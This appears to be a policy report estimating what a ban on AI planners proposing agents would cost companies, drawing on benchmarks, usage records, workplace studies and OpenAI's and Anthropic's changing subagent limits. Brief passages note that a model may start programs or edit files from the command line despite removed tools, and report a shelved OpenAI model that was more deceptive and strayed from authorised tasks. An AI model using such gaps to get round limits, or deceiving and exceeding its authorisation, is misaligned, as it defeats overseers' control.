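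Dividing a task that one agent does better also costs more money. OpenAI's list prices for Luna are $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, before discounts for repeated text. At those prices, the single agent's Terminal-Bench runs would cost about $900. The groups scored lower, and their runs would cost about $1,020 to $1,270. On the everyday tasks, one agent and SAIGE would each cost about $250.

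These Terminal-Bench results conflict with OpenAI's. On the same test, with models from the same family and up to four agents, OpenAI's groups gained 3.1 points while Yuan and colleagues' groups lost between 2 and 8. Sol is a stronger model than Luna and may divide tasks better. OpenAI could also build delegation into its own product, while Yuan and colleagues added a method to a finished model. Neither comparison separates the effects of these two differences, but a developer's own system is probably the better guide to what its customers would lose.

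### How many agents are enough

Limits on the number of agents may reduce performance very little. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SAIGE's score on everyday tasks rose from 62.5 with at most two agents to 71.8 with four, then fell to 64.0 with six. Letting subagents create their own subagents lowered the score with four agents from 71.8 to 66.4, and allowing a further level lowered it to 63.2.

A rule that allowed four agents and no nesting would therefore not have put a planner at a disadvantage in this experiment. It would also prevent the case that worries safety researchers most, in which one approved agent turns into hundreds. The best number of agents varies with the task. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in building applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, although total token use kept rising as the group grew.

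Moonshot's swarm of up to 100 subagents suggests that broad searches can use many more than four. A limit of four would remove such a product's main selling point, even if most customers' tasks never needed more.

### Agents that AI has designed

The agent ban restricts what a planner can design, so the disadvantage it creates also depends on whether AI designs better agents than people do. Hu, Lu and Clune tested this in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024). An AI model wrote the code for a new agent, tested it, stored it in an archive and used the archive to design the next one. The best designs beat hand-made ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 points on a mathematics test. Some also worked well on tests they were not designed for.

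The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, has a coding agent rewrite its own code. The system keeps an archive of working versions, any of which can be the starting point for another. Its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, rose from 20% to 50%, while the underlying language model stayed the same. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. But the first agent was deliberately simple, so these gains overstate the advantage over a good human design.

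More recent systems design agents while they work. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes main agents that generate a harness (the instructions, tools and procedures that surround a model) for each task. Its own system, PORCHESTRA, lets the main agent and subagents revise the harness together during the task. TDAG, one of the earlier methods in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, also generates a new subagent for each part of a task. With GPT-5.6 Luna, TDAG beat the single agent by 4.4 points on everyday tasks and 1.4 on research. It lost on tasks that were hard to divide, by 4.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.9 at writing whole programs.

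AI can also find cheaper designs. Kim and colleagues cite a system that searches for a suitable arrangement of agents for each request and matches the performance of other systems at 6% to 45% of their cost. For a company that runs millions of requests, these savings could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

A company could recover more of this loss by having people design its agents if each design serves many customers. A good agent for rebooking appointments can be used in thousands of clinics, so it matters little if a person takes a month to design it. But a company can't hire a programmer to design a new agent for every request. An agent ban would therefore do the most harm to products that generate agents to order, where people could not easily take over the design work.

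### Which tasks an agent ban would hurt

OpenAI's advice to developers matches most of these results. OpenAI recommends several agents for independent, bounded work, such as comparing documents, researching several sources or investigating different possible causes of a failure. It recommends a single agent when the task is short, each step depends on the one before, the steps must follow a fixed order, or several agents would be changing the same thing. The Codex guide, written when Codex created subagents only on request, adds that parallel agents suit reading better than writing, because agents that edit code at the same time can create conflicts.

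Many companies may have little work that benefits from subagents. In *Building an internal agent*, the engineer Will Larson describes adding them to his company's in-house agent. He had often thought the company needed them, but had always found an alternative that felt more natural. Once available, they were not particularly important to the company's existing work. They later became extremely useful in workflows controlled by ordinary code, which called a model for one specific decision and then resumed. This is one company's experience, but it suggests that the most useful form of delegation may be something between a script and an agent.

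A limit on subagents would mainly hurt firms that sell broad research, financial analysis or searches for security flaws. It would do little harm to firms whose work consists of short tasks or long chains of dependent steps, and it might save firms money on much of their coding.

The full agent ban would hurt many more tasks than a limit of one agent, because it also forbids the first agent. One agent can handle all of the clinic's calls, so the clinic would lose nothing under the limit, but the ban would require 20 more hours of staff time a week. In software, a single agent may be better at coding than a group, but the ban would forbid that agent too. None of these experiments compares an agent with a script or a person, so they cannot show how much would be lost by forbidding the first agent.

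Throwaway subagents, like throwaway programs, would recover part of the loss. If the hospital group wanted to compare ten suppliers, each subagent could read about one supplier and stop before anyone saw the plan. The planner would keep most of the advantage Anthropic found in research, but it could not propose an agent to check those suppliers' prices and safety records every day and decide when to switch.

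## What use records and workplace studies show about automation

Tests measure how much programs and agents help with tasks chosen by researchers. A company's loss under the rule also depends on how often its customers ask for something that automation would improve, and AI companies' usage records are the best evidence of that.

The records mostly count work that AI did, such as translating a contract. They rarely show whether AI proposed a program to translate every later contract, which the rule would forbid. Software is the main exception, because AI's work there is often writing programs that run by themselves.

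### Chat and business use

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, divides conversations into automation and augmentation. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document") or only sends corrections. In augmentation, the user learns something, works through the task with the model or asks for feedback.

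On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, augmentation and automation are almost level. Augmentation made up 53% of conversations in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Automation is more common among businesses that connect Claude to their own software through a programming interface. In September 2025, Anthropic found automation in 77% of this business use, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai.

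Much of the difference comes from who sends the request. On Claude.ai, a person reads the answer and can reply. Through the programming interface, a program usually sends the request and passes the answer on, so this traffic often comes from an autonomous component somebody has already built. The 77% figure is out of date, because the automation share of this traffic had fallen sharply by February 2026. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

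OpenAI distinguishes requests for information or advice ("asking") from requests for finished work ("doing"). In 2025, nearly half of ChatGPT messages were asking and 40% were doing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete or create something at work as outside it. OpenAI's public data on individual messages leave out enterprise customers and Codex, so they probably understate business use.

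None of these shares measures the demand for autonomous components, and they could overstate or understate it. A request to translate one letter counts as "automation" or "doing", though nothing keeps running afterwards. The clinic manager who wants fewer missed appointments is asking for advice, but the best answer includes an agent.

One category in the June report, conversations that produced a plan or strategy, comes closer to what a planner does. Of these conversations, 44% were for work and 49% were personal. The personal plans were most often travel itineraries and workout schedules, which an agent would seldom improve much. The work plans were mostly about starting a business or publishing content, where the best plan might well include a program that posts articles on schedule. Anthropic did not count how many of the plans included such a program.

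In a survey linked to the records of about 9,700 Claude users, just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs within ten years. A similar share hoped to work alongside AI on something meaningful, and many people presumably want both. About 30% of respondents had computing jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, so the public may feel differently.

### The growth of agents

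People delegate more when the product makes it easy. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork, but one human message in Claude Code. Some of this gap remained when the same model did the work, so a company that sold only an adviser would probably see less delegation even if its model were as good as its rivals'.

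*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of users of OpenAI's agent Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

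Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) gives Codex's share of all the text that Codex and ChatGPT produced:

| Users | Share produced by Codex |
|---|---|
| OpenAI employees | 99.8% |
| Other organisations | 63% |
| Individuals | 16.5% |

These shares exaggerate how many people use agents, because an agent writes far more per request than a chatbot. Only about 17% of active users in the outside organisations had used Codex, though that was up from almost none in August 2025. Use among OpenAI's own staff, who face few limits on cost or access, suggests how far the shift might go. A company that banned agents now would be taking them away from a growing number of customers.

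### When the product is a program

According to The Decoder, coding was the most common use of Claude.ai in February 2026, at 35%, and was shifting to Claude Code. In June, code and other technical work made up only about a sixth of what chat and Cowork produced. These figures don't show a fall in demand, because the June figure excludes Claude Code and is based on what conversations produced. A question about why a program crashed may have produced an explanation rather than code.

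An automation ban would hurt software work more than other work because software customers are asking for the automation itself. If a clinic can't have a reminder script, its staff can still phone patients. But an online booking system has to take bookings when nobody is at the desk. A list of tasks for staff can't do that, so the clinic would lose nearly all the value of its request.

A narrow reading of the ban would allow programs that act only when a person presses a button, such as a calculator, but little commercial software works that way. Even a word processor saves backup copies by itself, and websites, payment systems and databases have to respond whenever somebody connects. The ban could exempt users who explicitly ask for a program, but it would then be an ask-first rule extended to scripts. A ban on agents alone would let planners propose all of this ordinary software. A software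 company would then lose only the agents, though these are a growing part of what it sells.

Coding agents also make it easier to build what a planner was not allowed to suggest. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users, about 20% of them knowledge workers, a group it counts separately from developers. These knowledge workers increasingly use Codex to automate workflows and build small tools that once required an engineer. The clinic manager who thinks of automatic reminders may no longer need to hire a programmer, so a rule that covered planners but not coding agents would put that clinic at very little disadvantage.

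### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by how many pull requests (proposed changes to a program) each engineer got accepted. It paid for Cursor and Claude Code without setting a spending limit.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one organization and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The changes also got larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

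To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same in those months. By this estimate, AI use at the level reached by April 2026 multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, and could have come from AI that the whole company shared or from something else. AI's total effect was therefore to multiply output by between about 1.5 and 2.1.

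The size of the effect is uncertain because developers decided for themselves when to start using AI and how much to use it. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but this may be partly because more productive people use AI more. The company was also unusually well suited to AI. The gain was small and statistically uncertain in programs begun before 2022, and many companies depend on software at least that old.

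The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. That is some evidence that quality did not collapse, though reversals miss any defect that nobody has noticed. People were also checking less:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

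The review figures are more relevant to the rule than the doubling is. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while its reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs. If the company had insisted on written comments for 39% of changes, and reviewers had written no more than they did, it could have handled only about 1.7 times as many changes as before. It handled more by letting AI systems review changes and, late in the study, approve some of them. Those systems run without a person at each step, so a planner under an automation ban could not have recommended them. An agent ban would probably also forbid a system that decides what to approve.

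The AI was cheap, even though monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. In April 2026 it cost roughly $19 per pull request, so a rival that refused to use it would save very little money.

The study by He and colleagues does not separate tools that suggest code from agents that write and run it. Developers mostly used Cursor before the target and Claude Code after it, so the effect of changing tools can't be isolated from the effects of everything else that changed in the same months.

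### Suggestion tools against agents

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) separately estimates the effects of three kinds of tool, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete suggests code while the developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects it. A supervised agent edits files and runs programs while the developer watches. An unsupervised agent works on a task alone and submits a finished pull request.

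The researchers matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They didn't use developers from the same year because many who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version published for users.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Releases |
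|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +10% |
| Supervised agents | +741% | +109% | +20% |
| Unsupervised agents | +658% | +34% | not measured |

The comparison between autocomplete and agents is the closest that any workplace study comes to testing the agent ban. For every 100 commits a developer made without AI, a developer would make 136 with autocomplete alone and about 280 with all three tools, so giving up agents would roughly halve the number of commits. For every 100 releases without AI, there would be 110 with autocomplete alone and about 130 with all three tools, so giving up agents would reduce releases by only about 15%.

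The 15% figure is rough because most developers publish no releases in a typical period, so the estimate rests on a small part of the sample. Among the supervised agents, only Claude Code clearly raised releases, by 29%, while the estimates for GitHub's agent and Codex were close to zero. The autocomplete data come from 2022 and the agent data from 2025. Developers may also adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy. Commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI, and Demirer and colleagues treat that increase as the most this timing could explain.

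The gain shrinks on the way to a release because people still have to review, combine and test the code, the same kind of limit that Amdahl's law describes. The researchers represent this with a chain of stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. If one stage produces *A* times as much as before, and human effort at the next stage stays the same, their fitted model gives the next stage's increase as

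(0.25 + 0.75/*A*³)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplies lines of code by about 3.3, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, close to the measured 1.51. If that multiplier were infinite, the number of files would still rise only 1.59-fold. Repeating the calculation through to the last stage gives a maximum rise in releases of about 9%, however fast the code is written. The formula is a simplification that the researchers fitted to the autocomplete results, but it explains why agents achieve more than autocomplete. Agents also help with commits and pull requests, so human work limits fewer stages.

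A company that keeps people at every later stage therefore gains little from faster coding, so it would lose little by giving it up. Its disadvantage becomes serious once rivals also automate the later stages, as the company with the AI reviewers had begun to do.

More releases don't necessarily mean more value either. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents became common to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people have no time to find them. Either way, an app company that refused to use agents would lose few customers to the extra apps. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, such as the clinic's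 reminder script, where automation could save money without attracting any users.

The two studies differ on why the gains grow. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among early users of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025, and they attribute the growth more to better models than to practice. The second study, by He and colleagues, found that gains grew as developers used AI more, with no clear extra benefit for users after any of three model releases. The test for a release effect was weak because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release. If better models are responsible, a company that bans agents will fall further behind its competitors with every new model. If practice matters more, a company that drops the ban late will need months to catch up.

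In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa gave six models 40 statistical tasks in a controlled experiment, so the results don't depend on which tools people choose for themselves. A chatbot that could only write the code succeeded 84% of the time, and an agent that could also run and revise it succeeded 97% of the time. The agent therefore had about four-fifths fewer failures. As in the benchmark tests, a planner could keep most of this gain by running throwaway programs.

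### Lasting programs that AI has written

Google uses a rule that AI wrote to help assign jobs to machines in its data centres. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has language models write many versions of a program, scores each one automatically and uses the best as the starting point for more. Google applied it to Borg, the software that assigns the jobs. When a machine runs out of memory while its processors are still half idle, the spare processing power is wasted. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that reduces this waste by scoring how well a job fits a machine.

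When Google DeepMind announced *AlphaEvolve* in 2025, the formula had been in use for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. In a fleet of a million machines, that would equal 7,000 extra machines. Google preferred the formula to a system trained by reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read and correct it.

An agent ban would have allowed this plan because the formula is a script, but an automation ban would have forbidden it. No human procedure could replace the formula, because people cannot assign jobs to machines that quickly. Google has many engineers who could have written such a formula but had not, so it is a good example of automation that a company may miss if its planner is not allowed to suggest it. But engineers had already chosen the problem and defined how to score success, which left the AI a much easier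 task than finding the opportunity itself.

AI has also rewritten very large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines in 11 days. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by the newsletter Engineer's Codex, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000. By that estimate, a team of five paid $200,000 a year each would have cost at least $1 million and finished most of a year later, giving competitors time to get ahead.

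In both rewrites, people had decided what to build before AI started. The rewrites are strong evidence that AI can build lasting software cheaply, but not that a planner would have thought of it. A strict automation ban would stop a planner from proposing to replace one version of Bun with another, even though the replacement adds no new kind of automation.

### Faster work and faster progress

Anthropic's staff now work alongside far more agents than people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour employees worked. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. Employees' attention then became the limit. Even those in non-technical jobs would need half their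 working week to read everything their agents wrote, so staff have begun building tools to monitor the agents. Automation thus creates demand for more automation, and a planner under the rule could not help build it.

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that more code does not necessarily mean faster progress. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If the same is true of other companies, one that gave up automated coding would fall much further behind in code than in research.

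That position may not last. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind leader, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Steady progress also doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing before then. If new ideas get harder to find, as in Sytsma's model, a laboratory without AI-written code might have slowed down, and Google DeepMind had no such laboratory to compare itself with.

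## How AI companies have set and loosened limits on creating agents

AI companies already limit how their own products create agents. OpenAI gave its coding agent Codex an ask-first rule, then loosened it in steps. Anthropic loosened its limits, tightened them and loosened them again. Both companies acted mainly to control costs, so their history shows what happens to a limit that loses a company little business. In 2026, companies also gave up performance, sales or time for safety, and those cases are better evidence of what they might accept under a rule against AI planners building agents.

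The product limits apply to subagents, which an agent creates while it works and usually stops when the task is done, whereas the rule applies to agents that a planner proposes for somebody to build. So a company could remove every limit on subagents and still forbid its planner to propose a booking agent for the clinic.

### Codex under the ask-first rule

Subagents became a standard part of Codex in March 2026, after several weeks of preview. In *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, Willison found them very similar to those in Claude Code. In May, OpenAI told users that Codex would create subagents only when asked, with instructions such as "spawn two agents" or "delegate this work in parallel".

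In June, Codex's default settings also limited subagents to six open at once and one level, so subagents could not create their own. The limit on levels matters because the total grows quickly with each one. If every agent creates three more, one level produces 3 subagents, three levels produce 39 in total and five produce 363.

OpenAI advised users to keep the one-level limit unless they specifically needed more. It warned that with a higher limit, a broad instruction could set off repeated rounds of delegation, using more tokens, taking longer and putting more load on the user's computer. Capping the number of subagents open at once would not remove the cost and unpredictability of deeper delegation.

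These reasons concern expense and reliability more than safety. Predictability matters somewhat for safety, since people cannot easily supervise agents they did not expect. But OpenAI dealt with harmful actions separately, by giving each subagent the same restrictions as the main agent on what it could change.

The ask-first rule let users decide whether to create agents but did not limit how many one request could create. With an experimental feature, a user could give Codex a spreadsheet and one instruction, and Codex would create a subagent for every row. A hospital group with a list of 1,000 suppliers could start 1,000 subagents with a single request, though only a few would work at a time.

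### How OpenAI loosened it

Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* that the ask-first rule made people who used many subagents repeat their permission turn after turn, while some company administrators wanted to switch subagents off completely. On June 22, OpenAI released a version of Codex with one setting that disabled subagents and another that let Codex create them whenever it judged them useful. The ask-first rule remained the default.

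The same version let users set one token budget for a main agent and all its subagents. Codex stopped the current turn when the budget ran out. This controlled spending more directly than the ask-first rule did, which removed one of the main reasons for that rule.

On July 9, OpenAI launched Ultra, which runs four agents by default and had scored two or three points higher than a single agent. Extra token use had been a reason to limit subagents, but customers could now pay for it. Ultra was available in Codex on Plus and higher plans, but in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, only Pro and Enterprise customers had it. OpenAI had staggered the rollout of the underlying model, GPT-5.6, at the US government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). But the broad release included Ultra from the first day.

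Agents also became much cheaper to run. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% on the web-search test BrowseComp at a cost of $33.27. Three months later, the small GPT-5.6 Luna model scored 84.0% for $1.33. A customer could therefore run 25 new agents for the price of one older agent, with about the same performance on this kind of search. After a price drop that large, a limit meant to save tokens is hard to justify.

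By early September, Ultra could delegate without being asked in ChatGPT Work if parallel agents would clearly improve speed or quality. At most other settings, the user still had to ask. Codex on a user's own computer also required a request, but the request could now come from a project's written instructions or from a skill, a reusable set of directions for a type of task. In June, according to Vaughan, project instructions could not override the ask-first setting. Somebody who opens a colleague's project may now start subagents without asking for any, because the request is already in the colleague's file.

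The one-level limit also became less prominent. In August, *The Codex Agents Dashboard* (Vaughan, 2026) still described it as the default, but OpenAI's September list of settings no longer included it.

The loosest version is the one OpenAI sells to software developers through its programming interface. In November, OpenAI set no fixed limit there on the number of levels or the total number of subagents. By default, three subagents could work at once, and developers could raise that number without limit. OpenAI kept the ask-first rule only as a sample instruction that developers could add to their products. It also offered a sample instruction for the model to delegate whenever this would materially improve speed or quality.

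These steps involved more than one product. The programming interface is for developers building their own software, who have to switch the feature on. Codex on a user's own computer still had a form of the ask-first rule in September. OpenAI mostly added looser options alongside the old rule.

### What a cheap limit can show

A user can satisfy the ask-first rule with one sentence, so the rule probably lost OpenAI few customers. OpenAI still launched Ultra less than four months after subagents became a standard part of Codex. This fits the condition that a company keeps a limit only while the business it loses is smaller than the harm it avoids plus the expected penalties. The main harm OpenAI avoided was wasted tokens, and that harm shrank as tokens became cheaper and users could set budgets. Meanwhile, the business at stake grew because groups of agents had begun to outperform single agents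 on tasks customers would pay for.

A company that adopts a limit to save money will probably drop it once the limit no longer saves money. Supporters of the agent ban therefore can't treat today's ask-first settings as a first step towards that ban.

OpenAI's quick decision to give up a Codex limit that cost it little does not mean it would give up an expensive one even sooner. It had never presented the rule as necessary for safety, so it did not have to choose between a serious danger and lost sales, and nobody could accuse it of breaking a promise. The Codex case does not show what OpenAI would do if a limit on agents cost it 15% of its profit but prevented accidents that could cost it more.

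### Claude Code and other products

Anthropic began with a stricter limit on levels of subagents and then changed its policy several times. Before June 2026, subagents in Claude Code could not create other subagents, according to claudefa.st, a blog that quotes Anthropic's earlier documentation. In late May, Anthropic added a feature in which Claude writes a script that directs dozens to hundreds of subagents, according to its weekly notes (Anthropic, 2026). In June it let subagents create their own subagents, up to five levels deep, and explained that the cap was meant to prevent "runaway concurrent trees" (Anthropic, 2026).

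Six weeks later, Anthropic tightened the limits. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026) reports that a version released on July 19 instructed Claude not to create subagents unless the user asked. A request to be thorough was no longer enough. The new instructions emphasised the cost of subagents, each of which starts without the main agent's context and has to rebuild it. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026) reports that another version followed on July 21. According to that version's release notes, copied in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217*, subagents could no longer create others by default, and at most 20 could run at once, so that one message could not start an unlimited number.

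Anthropic made these changes within two weeks of OpenAI's launch of Ultra, so a rival's looser product did not stop it from adopting an ask-first rule. But the limits also saved its customers money, and most of the limits did not last. By late November, Anthropic described Claude as delegating automatically, with up to three levels of subagents by default. The cap of 20 remained, except in one high-powered mode, and there was no limit on the total over a session.

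Other products differ even more. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, allows five levels of subagents by default, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. Each agent may have up to five active subagents, which OpenClaw also justifies as protection against runaway growth. If every agent used its full allowance, there would be 3,905 subagents, though separate limits would prevent most of them from running at the same time. Open WebUI, an interface for running AI models on one's own servers, doesn't allow subagents to delegate at all.

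| Product | Date, 2026 | Default levels of subagents | Default number at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | June | 1 | 6 |
| OpenAI's programming interface | November | No fixed limit | 3 |
| Claude Code | November | 3 | 20 |
| OpenClaw | September | 5 | 5 for each agent |
| Open WebUI | September | 1 | Adjustable |

Open WebUI also bars subagents from setting timers, which could start work later without a person. This is a small ban on automation, although its purpose is to stop delegation from growing without limit. Products with such different limits can coexist partly because most users seem to gain little from deep nesting. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, letting subagents create their own subagents lowered the score.

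Companies enforce these limits by instructing the model or by removing its tools, and the difference would matter for the rule. In July, Anthropic told Claude when not to create subagents, which works only if the model obeys. At the depth limit, Claude Code normally removes the tool for creating agents, so obedience matters less. However, an agent that can type commands may still be able to start another program that way. Similarly, Anthropic notes in its documentation that a subagent without editing tools can still change files from the command line. A planner is even harder to restrain because it needs no special tool to write "build an agent" in a plan. A company would have to check the plan itself.

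### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave, and neither document bans models from creating agents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires a model that works by itself for a long time to stay within a scope agreed with the user, which covers the smaller goals it may pursue and the side effects that are acceptable. The model should pause for approval before going beyond that scope. The document's examples of actions with side effects include directing another autonomous agent, spending money and running code.

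Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) assumes that Claude will sometimes direct other agents. Claude is then like their customer, and should treat what they send back as information, not orders. The document also says Claude should not seek power without authorisation or help other AI systems escape human control.

Both documents restrain what a model does more than what it recommends. If the clinic's manager asks how to reduce missed appointments, a planner that starts a booking agent without permission could exceed its agreed scope, but one that only recommends the agent, and explains it honestly, would normally comply with both documents. Karnofsky described this gap in 2012, when he noted that his tool AI could still suggest building another AI. Neither company has promised to close the gap, so neither would face a penalty for selling planners that propose agents.

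OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid some kinds of advice, even when this costs them business. OpenAI reported in July that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It admitted that the safeguards could interfere with harmless work, and let users retry blocked requests on a less capable model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused most of the questions in a genomics test, so OpenAI left it out of the published comparison. OpenAI's own best model scored 28.7% on the test.

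Like the agent ban, these restrictions forbid a kind of content no matter who asks for it. The competitive disadvantage can also be very visible, as in the genomics test, where a rival could advertise a score and Anthropic had none. Anthropic has kept strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.2, but lets organisations in those fields apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. An agent ban could have similar exemptions for approved customers, but they would recover less of the lost business, because people in almost every industry can use automation, while relatively few need advanced biology.

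### Moonshot's weaker hacking model

Moonshot accepted a loss of hacking ability when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate.

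Moonshot could accept this loss partly because the model had improved so much. The previous model had scored 33%, and the new one still improved on that by 48 points instead of 57.5. The loss also mainly affected customers who wanted help with hacking, including legitimate security firms. Moonshot evidently kept its place in the wider market. In early December, the model led all others with publicly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

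The loss may last longer for Moonshot than the safety benefit does for everyone else, because Moonshot published the model's weights in November and other people can train the missing skills back in. For cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic instead keep the ability in the model and restrict who can use it. They can do this because customers reach their models through the companies' own services.

An agent ban would differ from Moonshot's sacrifice, which weakened its model at something that most customers never ask for. A rapid improvement also hid most of Moonshot's loss. A planner company could similarly release a much better model in the same month it adopted the ban, and its customers might notice only that plans had improved. But this would work only until rivals had equally good models without the ban.

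### OpenAI's shelved model

In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

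The competitive disadvantage was real but brief, because OpenAI went without the improved model for only a matter of weeks before releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also did not withhold the whole generation, since its November guide for developers includes GPT-6.1 Sol. Rivals continued to release models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

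OpenAI's safety and business interests also partly aligned. Customers do not want an agent that deceives them or does things they have not authorised, and a serious failure would have hurt OpenAI's reputation. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will delay a product it considers defective, but weaker evidence that it would give up an agent that worked well, as the ban would often require.

A temporary loss is also much easier to accept than a permanent one. Suppose a company makes $1 billion in profit a year and holding back reduces that by 5%. A six-week delay would cost it about $6 million in total, while a permanent ban would cost $50 million every year, and more if rivals' agents keep improving.

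### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company that keeps doing research during a delay can start the later training run with better methods, and its rivals keep working too. The estimate suggests that one company's pause may not make the world much safer, and that the delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks of progress.

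Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. It calls this an experiment, so it has not committed to keeping the wait. The amount of work lost depends on how much better the new model is than the one researchers already have. If the new model would make them 20% more productive, each wait loses about 3 days of ordinary work, or about 11 days a year with four new models. Larger improvements between models would increase both the lost work and the temptation to skip the wait.

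This wait resembles the agent ban more than the training delay does, because it limits how people may use a finished and useful AI system. Anthropic would give up some of its best agents' work in an area where rivals could gain on it. But the wait ends after two weeks, while the agent ban would last as long as the company sold the planner.

Anthropic's third measure could be the most expensive. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, with no fixed end date. If the filters are ready before the next model is, the pause will cost almost nothing. If they take many months, customers will be able to buy better models elsewhere, and Anthropic will have to decide how much business it is willing to lose.

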